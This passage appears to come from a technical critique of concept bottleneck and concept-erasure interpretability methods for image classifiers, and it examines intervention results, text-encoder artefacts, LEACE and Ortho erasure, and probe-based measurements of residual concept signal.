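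The supplement to *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* reports two interventions. One uses ten ImageNet classes with five concepts each, such as "cross" and "tower" for churches. Setting the scores of the correct class's five concepts to zero lowered the ResNet-50 model's accuracy from 96.8% to 76.0%, and four other models lost about as much. The other uses 140 photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. The five models were initially 53% to 54% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Shrinking all scores except those for bird concepts raised accuracy by 4 to 6 points, which means six to nine more photographs were classified correctly.

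Both interventions change the new concept layer, as the "a hat" edit did. The drop of about 20 points also follows partly from how the method sets its weights. It gives a concept a large weight for a class when their text vectors are similar, so removing closely related concepts should lower that class's score. Removing five concepts that belong to another class would provide a baseline.

### What the text encoder still contributes

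Without CLIP, the meaning of the concepts still comes from outside the backbone, through a text encoder. During training, the map receives only class probabilities and class names. If the text encoder puts "goldfish" and "orange" close together, a photograph that the map places near "goldfish" also scores highly for "orange". A photograph of a white goldfish could get much the same score. Two woodpecker photographs with the same class probabilities have identical training targets, whether or not the head is visible, so the map can again score a concept from the class alone.

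The method's errors show the encoder's influence. For the drake, a male duck, the top concepts included "Rihanna" and "lyric", because the encoder associates the word "drake" with the musician. For the African grey, a parrot, they included "tanzania" and "purple". According to the supplement, such associations make up only about 0.01% of the prediction score. But with 20,000 concepts, the average concept contributes 0.005%, so the correct concepts may also contribute very little.

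With three alternative text encoders, the ResNet-50's accuracy before the concept layer stayed between 75.73% and 75.80%. Comparing the four encoders' concept scores on the same photographs would be more informative. The top concepts also overlap considerably with CLIP's (normalised mutual information of 0.68 to 0.71, on a scale from 0 to 1), which Sammani and colleagues take as a sign that the method finds the right concepts. But two text encoders that associate the same words with "goldfish" could produce some of that overlap using only the image's class.

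The map has two hidden layers, so a concept score may reflect a nonlinear combination of backbone features that the original last layer never computes. Matching the classifier's output still has an advantage over training on true labels, because it also reproduces the classifier's mistakes. This matching constrains which class the new model predicts, but the text encoder determines how that prediction is divided among thousands of words.

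### What else disappears with a concept

Concepts that occur together are hard to remove separately from the original features. Suppose one feature, s, tracks the species and another, h, tracks head colour. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The original classifier uses only s, so setting h to zero leaves its score unchanged. LEACE must also remove the part of s that predicts head colour, so it replaces (s, h) with (s − 0.8h, 0). This removes 64% of the variance in s and may change the prediction, even though the classifier never used h.

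Ortho protects the other named concepts, but it can move the image vector far from its starting point, where the map back to the backbone may be unreliable. Suppose the text vectors for "wheels" and "car" are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and an image has the same vector as "car". Subtracting the image's "wheels" component leaves (0, 0.6), which lowers its "car" score from 1 to 0.36. Ortho keeps that score at 1 by moving the image vector to (0, 1.67). Ortho also can't protect information that has no name on the concept list.

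Erasure can also remove too little. Canizales and colleagues trained separate linear probes on labelled images to measure concepts in the backbone. On images with wheels, the average "wheels" strength was 0.92. Erasing "wheels" in CLIP's space and mapping back reduced it only to 0.79, while erasing "ears" reduced it to 0.84. If a prediction doesn't change after such an erasure, that doesn't show that the classifier ignores wheels, because most of the wheel signal is still there.

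Another of their tests separates the loss caused by the two maps from the loss caused by erasure. The table shows the measured strength of "horns".

| Backbone | Original features | To CLIP and back, nothing erased | "Wings" erased | "Horns" erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| VGG19 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.28 |

On both backbones, erasing "horns" had a larger effect than erasing "wings", so the intervention is somewhat selective. But VGG19 lost more than half of its "horns" signal before any erasure, when its features were mapped into CLIP's space and back. Canizales and colleagues exclude images whose prediction changes at this stage, which avoids the most obvious errors but limits their results to decisions that the mapping leaves unchanged. Adding only the mapped difference between the erased and unerased vectors to the original features would keep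 the information that CLIP's space can't represent.

Editing the photograph avoids the need to choose an erasure direction. If an editor repaints only a woodpecker's head, running the backbone on both versions gives the change in features, Δ, directly, and w · Δ is the exact effect on the original class score. Repainting a patch of the same size elsewhere would show how much of that effect comes from the editing itself.
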